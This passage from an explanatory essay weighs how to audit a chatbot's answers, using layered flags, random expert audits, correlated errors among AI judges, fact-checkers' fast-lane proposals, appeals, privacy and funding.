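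If the experts spent the random audit's 400 daily readings on answers that two independent layers had flagged, they would find about 284 more errors a day. But without the random audit, they could miss a serious change in the model. Suppose an update doubles the error rate to 2%, but the new errors are so plausible that the first layer flags only 40% of wrong answers. It would still flag 8,000 wrong answers and 49,000 good ones, almost exactly as before, while unflagged errors would rise from 2,000 to 12,000. A week of random audits would find about 56 errors instead of 28.

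Flags also depend on who does the flagging. Several of the 29 professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* said people often flag posts out of political loyalty rather than concern for accuracy. If one party's supporters flag a chatbot's answers more eagerly than the other's, experts who look only at flags may conclude the chatbot is biased when it isn't.

The accuracy of a random audit depends on the experts who do it. In Popov and colleagues' translation study, each expert missed about a third of the severe errors that another expert had marked. If the auditors missed errors at the same rate, finding four errors in 400 answers would suggest that there were really six.

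### When two layers miss the same errors

The auditor can also use a second layer to catch more errors, by sending an answer to the experts if either layer flags it. Suppose each layer misses 30% of serious errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But if the second layer, like the first, flags 5% of good answers, the experts would get nearly twice as many false alarms.

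In practice, layers often miss the same things. Two groups of volunteers may trust the same mistaken news article, or paste an answer into the same chatbot and ask whether it is right. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both layers miss is then:

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7

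| ρ | Share missed by both | Errors missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 900 |
| 0.21 | 13% | 1,340 |
| 0.56 | 21% | 2,080 |
| 1 | 30% | 3,000 |

The two middle values come from measurements of AI judges, models that assess other models' outputs. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had such judges pick the better of two answers when the right choice was known. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open models, and 0.56 for three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). The correlation may differ for layers that flag errors instead of comparing answers, so the table shows only how much correlated errors could matter.

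Hossain and colleagues also calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

By this measure, the ten small judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models about 1.4. Each leading model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error rate was about 8%, so when one was wrong, another was wrong too about 60% of the time.

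Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. On the same test, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of models from one company (0.40). Mixing strong and weak models did make the panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so adding independent judges helps only if they are also accurate enough.

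An auditor can't assume that a verdict is correct because several models agree on it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

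Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Kohli also estimated that human panels are about twice as independent as model panels, but this standard favors people. Several of the models Kohli tested are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones. The random audit should therefore include answers that every AI judge approved. Experts' verdicts on those answers would also show which mistakes the judges share.

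### Giving each layer different questions

Layers are less likely to miss the same errors if they check in different ways, such as running the code or opening the source. They can also answer different questions. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eye of Judgement* for POLLUX, a test of how well models write in Russian. Experts wrote 2,100 requests, seven models produced 11,500 answers, and reviewers scored each answer on about 16 criteria.

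A crowd panel looked for problems that any fluent reader could see, such as excessive repetition or garbled text, and judged whether the answer sounded natural. Panels of lawyers, scientists, writers, translators and other specialists rated matters such as terminology, factual accuracy or the quality of a rhyme. Professional editors assessed spelling and grammar. Both the crowd and the specialists rated how useful an answer was and the general impression it made.

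Three to five people usually rated each of the crowd's criteria, but only two experts rated each specialist criterion because there were not enough experts. This is a weakness because there is no majority when two experts disagree. The experts disagreed on 15,300 of the ratings, and Martynov and colleagues averaged the scores. An auditor could send such disagreements to a third expert, at least when the error might be serious.

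*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of judgments about how native-like a model's answers sound. The researchers recruited annotators for 47 language varieties from the regions where each is spoken. At least three annotators rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and whether the facts and tone suited the place. One or two trained experts per language gave the annotators feedback and supplied reference ratings for some of the answers.

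The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Clear instructions and a screening test for unreliable annotators probably helped. But when a language has only one expert, the annotators may all learn that person's habits. If the expert dislikes a regional phrase, annotators may start marking it down too, and their agreement will rise even though the ratings become less accurate.

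In the running example, the auditor could use both designs. General reviewers would remove garbled or off-topic answers before the specialists saw them. For local mistakes, where the evidence on experts and crowds is thinnest, the auditor would recruit several people from the place in question and have an expert check a sample of their verdicts.

### What can AI judges take over?

Only AI judges could plausibly read all 1,000,000 answers, so they fit best in the first layer. It is less clear whether they can also replace experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 labeling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already completed. Four models averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy when they answered directly. The best score on one legal task was 86.5%, but on another it was only 47%. Accuracy rose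 when several models discussed their answers, although one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer even when it was wrong.

Those models are long out of date, and newer judges often do better. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. For some tasks, a model is already a better substitute for an expert than a crowd is. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two AI judges with crowd workers who rated summaries. The models agreed with experts much more than the crowd did on whether a summary was coherent, relevant and consistent with its source, though neither group matched the experts on fluency.

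High agreement can be misleading, however. One judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) also warns about testing an AI judge against a single label that combines several people's ratings, as researchers often do. If the people disagreed, the judge can seem to match or beat them just by siding with the majority, and nobody notices that the question had no clear answer.

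AI judges that agree with one another are not necessarily right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a scoring guide that five AI judges had interpreted differently. The judges then agreed with one another more when scoring a set of summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably increase.

*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning based on German exam problems, reports a more worrying result for auditors. Human graders' scores for the same solution were typically about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale, and the main AI judge fell well within that spread. It came at least as close to an expert's grade as three of the five human graders did on human-written solutions, but it did worse than all five on AI-written ones. The sample had only 45 solutions, but the five other AI judges also did worse on AI-written work. An auditor who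 tests a judge on human writing could therefore trust it too much on model outputs.

AI judges may also measure improvement poorly. Whitehouse and colleagues used an AI judge as a reward model to improve a small model's language skills. Human raters confirmed the answers had improved, but AI judges put the gain 0.6 points higher than people did.

Developers should also test a judge separately on each thing it has to assess, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends for medicine. A judge that is good at spotting missing facts may still be bad at recognizing unsafe treatment. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), AI judges relied too much on whether an answer used the same words as the official one, and often missed errors of context. In the running example, an AI judge could therefore make the first pass and help rank the flags, but people should do the random audit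 so that the auditor isn't using the judge to measure its own mistakes.

### The fact-checkers' fast lane

Professional fact-checkers have proposed similar combinations for social media. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), an association of more than 60 organizations, wants platforms to run professional fact-checking alongside programs like Community Notes, or to merge the two. *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025) suggests a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers. A platform could approve their notes automatically, give their votes extra weight, or have them check one another's notes. Fact-checkers would also see users' requests and draft notes in real time, which would alert them to false claims that are starting to spread.

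Stephan Mündges (2026), the network's coordinator, adds in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* that fact-checkers could verify volunteers' notes so that urgent ones would not have to wait for a vote. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, proposes a narrower fast track for critical threats.

Like the Oversight Board, EFCSN (2026) argues that Meta should keep working with fact-checkers. It reports that only 900 community notes became visible in the first six months of Meta's American program, while fact-checkers' work in the European Union led to labels on about 35 million Facebook posts over a similar period. The comparison shows that Meta's notes reached few posts. It doesn't show that fact-checkers did tens of thousands of times as much checking, because the first figure counts notes and the second counts posts, and a single fact-check can put labels on many posts.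 The American program had also only just started.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers whose organizations operate in 41 countries. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many wanted volunteers to handle simple, low-risk claims, such as old photos presented as new, while professionals investigated complex or dangerous ones. The researchers used the interviews to develop a system in which users flag posts, AI assigns each one to volunteers or professionals, and volunteers can pass hard cases to the professionals.

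Nobody has tested the whole system, but the running example suggests that the experts could receive too many cases. If AI sent 90% of the 57,500 flags to volunteers, the experts would still have 5,750, almost three times as many as they could read. The AI could also wrongly send a dangerous answer to volunteers who did not recognize the danger. Letting volunteers pass cases up to the experts would help, but experts should also check a random sample of what the AI sent to volunteers.

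The main objection to a fast lane is that it could lose the crowd's trust. If an expert's note can skip the vote, volunteers may feel that their ratings no longer matter, and readers who distrust fact-checkers may start to distrust every note. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, describes the underlying tension in *The trust consensus paradox*: the features that make notes credible also limit their use against harmful and polarizing claims.

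Mündges replies that a fact does not need a vote to be true. He also notes that X notes linking to fact-checks are twice as likely to win agreement, which suggests that raters do not automatically reject fact-checkers' work. But those raters could reject the notes, and they might react differently to a note they could not block. Fact-checkers also have a financial interest in the proposal. A platform could test the objection by giving the fast lane to a random half of eligible notes, labeling them as the work of professionals, and comparing how readers and volunteers respond.

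This objection is weaker against an AI developer, because few users expect to vote on whether a drug dose is correct. The developer could let an expert who finds a dangerous error block that kind of answer at once, and have a second expert review the decision within a day.

### Appeals

Experts make mistakes too, so people need a way to challenge their verdicts. The EFCSN comment reports that fewer than 4% of appealed fact-checks on Facebook led to reinstatement, compared with over 60% for other moderated content, and presents this as a sign of accuracy. That may be right, but the people who heard the appeals may also have been reluctant to overrule the fact-checkers.

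When someone appeals a verdict in a model audit, a different expert should judge the answer again without knowing the first verdict. The auditor should also send some unappealed verdicts through the same process. If the second expert overturned those as often as the appealed ones, appeals would be of little use for finding wrong verdicts. Appeals will also be one-sided, because the developer's staff may challenge a verdict that an answer was wrong, but a user who received a bad answer seldom learns that an expert approved it.

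### Private conversations

A random audit requires experts to read conversations from people who never asked for a review, including some about illnesses, debts or marriages. A detailed story can identify someone even with the names removed. The developer could ask for permission, but people who agree may ask different questions from those who refuse, so the sample would no longer be random. Volunteers should not see private chats without the user's consent, so the fact-checkers' volunteer tier would be limited mostly to public outputs.

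Auditors can avoid reading private chats by writing their own questions, and POLLUX shows how to base these on what people really ask. Martynov and colleagues used a public collection of chatbot conversations to identify the kinds of requests people make, then had experts write new requests of each kind. To check that such requests are realistic enough, a developer could compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on real requests from users who gave permission. If the error rate were much higher on the real requests, the invented ones would be too easy.

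### Who pays?

Niwa and colleagues spent about $85 per answer. At that rate, reading 2,000 answers a day would cost $170,000 a day, or about $62 million a year. That is 17 cents for each of the million answers the model gives a day. POLLUX was much cheaper, at $262,316 for 11,500 answers, or about $23 each, but it paid reviewers only $10.73 an hour on average. Some specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer doctors, so a 34-minute check could cost over $280.

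The fact-checkers in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* doubted that a system could depend on unpaid volunteers indefinitely, and the researchers want platforms to support professional fact-checkers financially. That support can shrink quickly. EFCSN's *Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026) reports that Meta cut its payments to fact-checkers by about 25% for 2026.

The developer is the obvious party to pay for an audit of its model, but it could then cut the auditors' budget in response to bad results. EFCSN asks for both fair pay and editorial independence, and an auditor needs both. The developer could commit the money several years in advance to an outside body that hires the experts, draws the random sample and publishes the error rate. The developer would still control access to the answers, so the outside body would also need a way to confirm that its sample was drawn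 from all of them.
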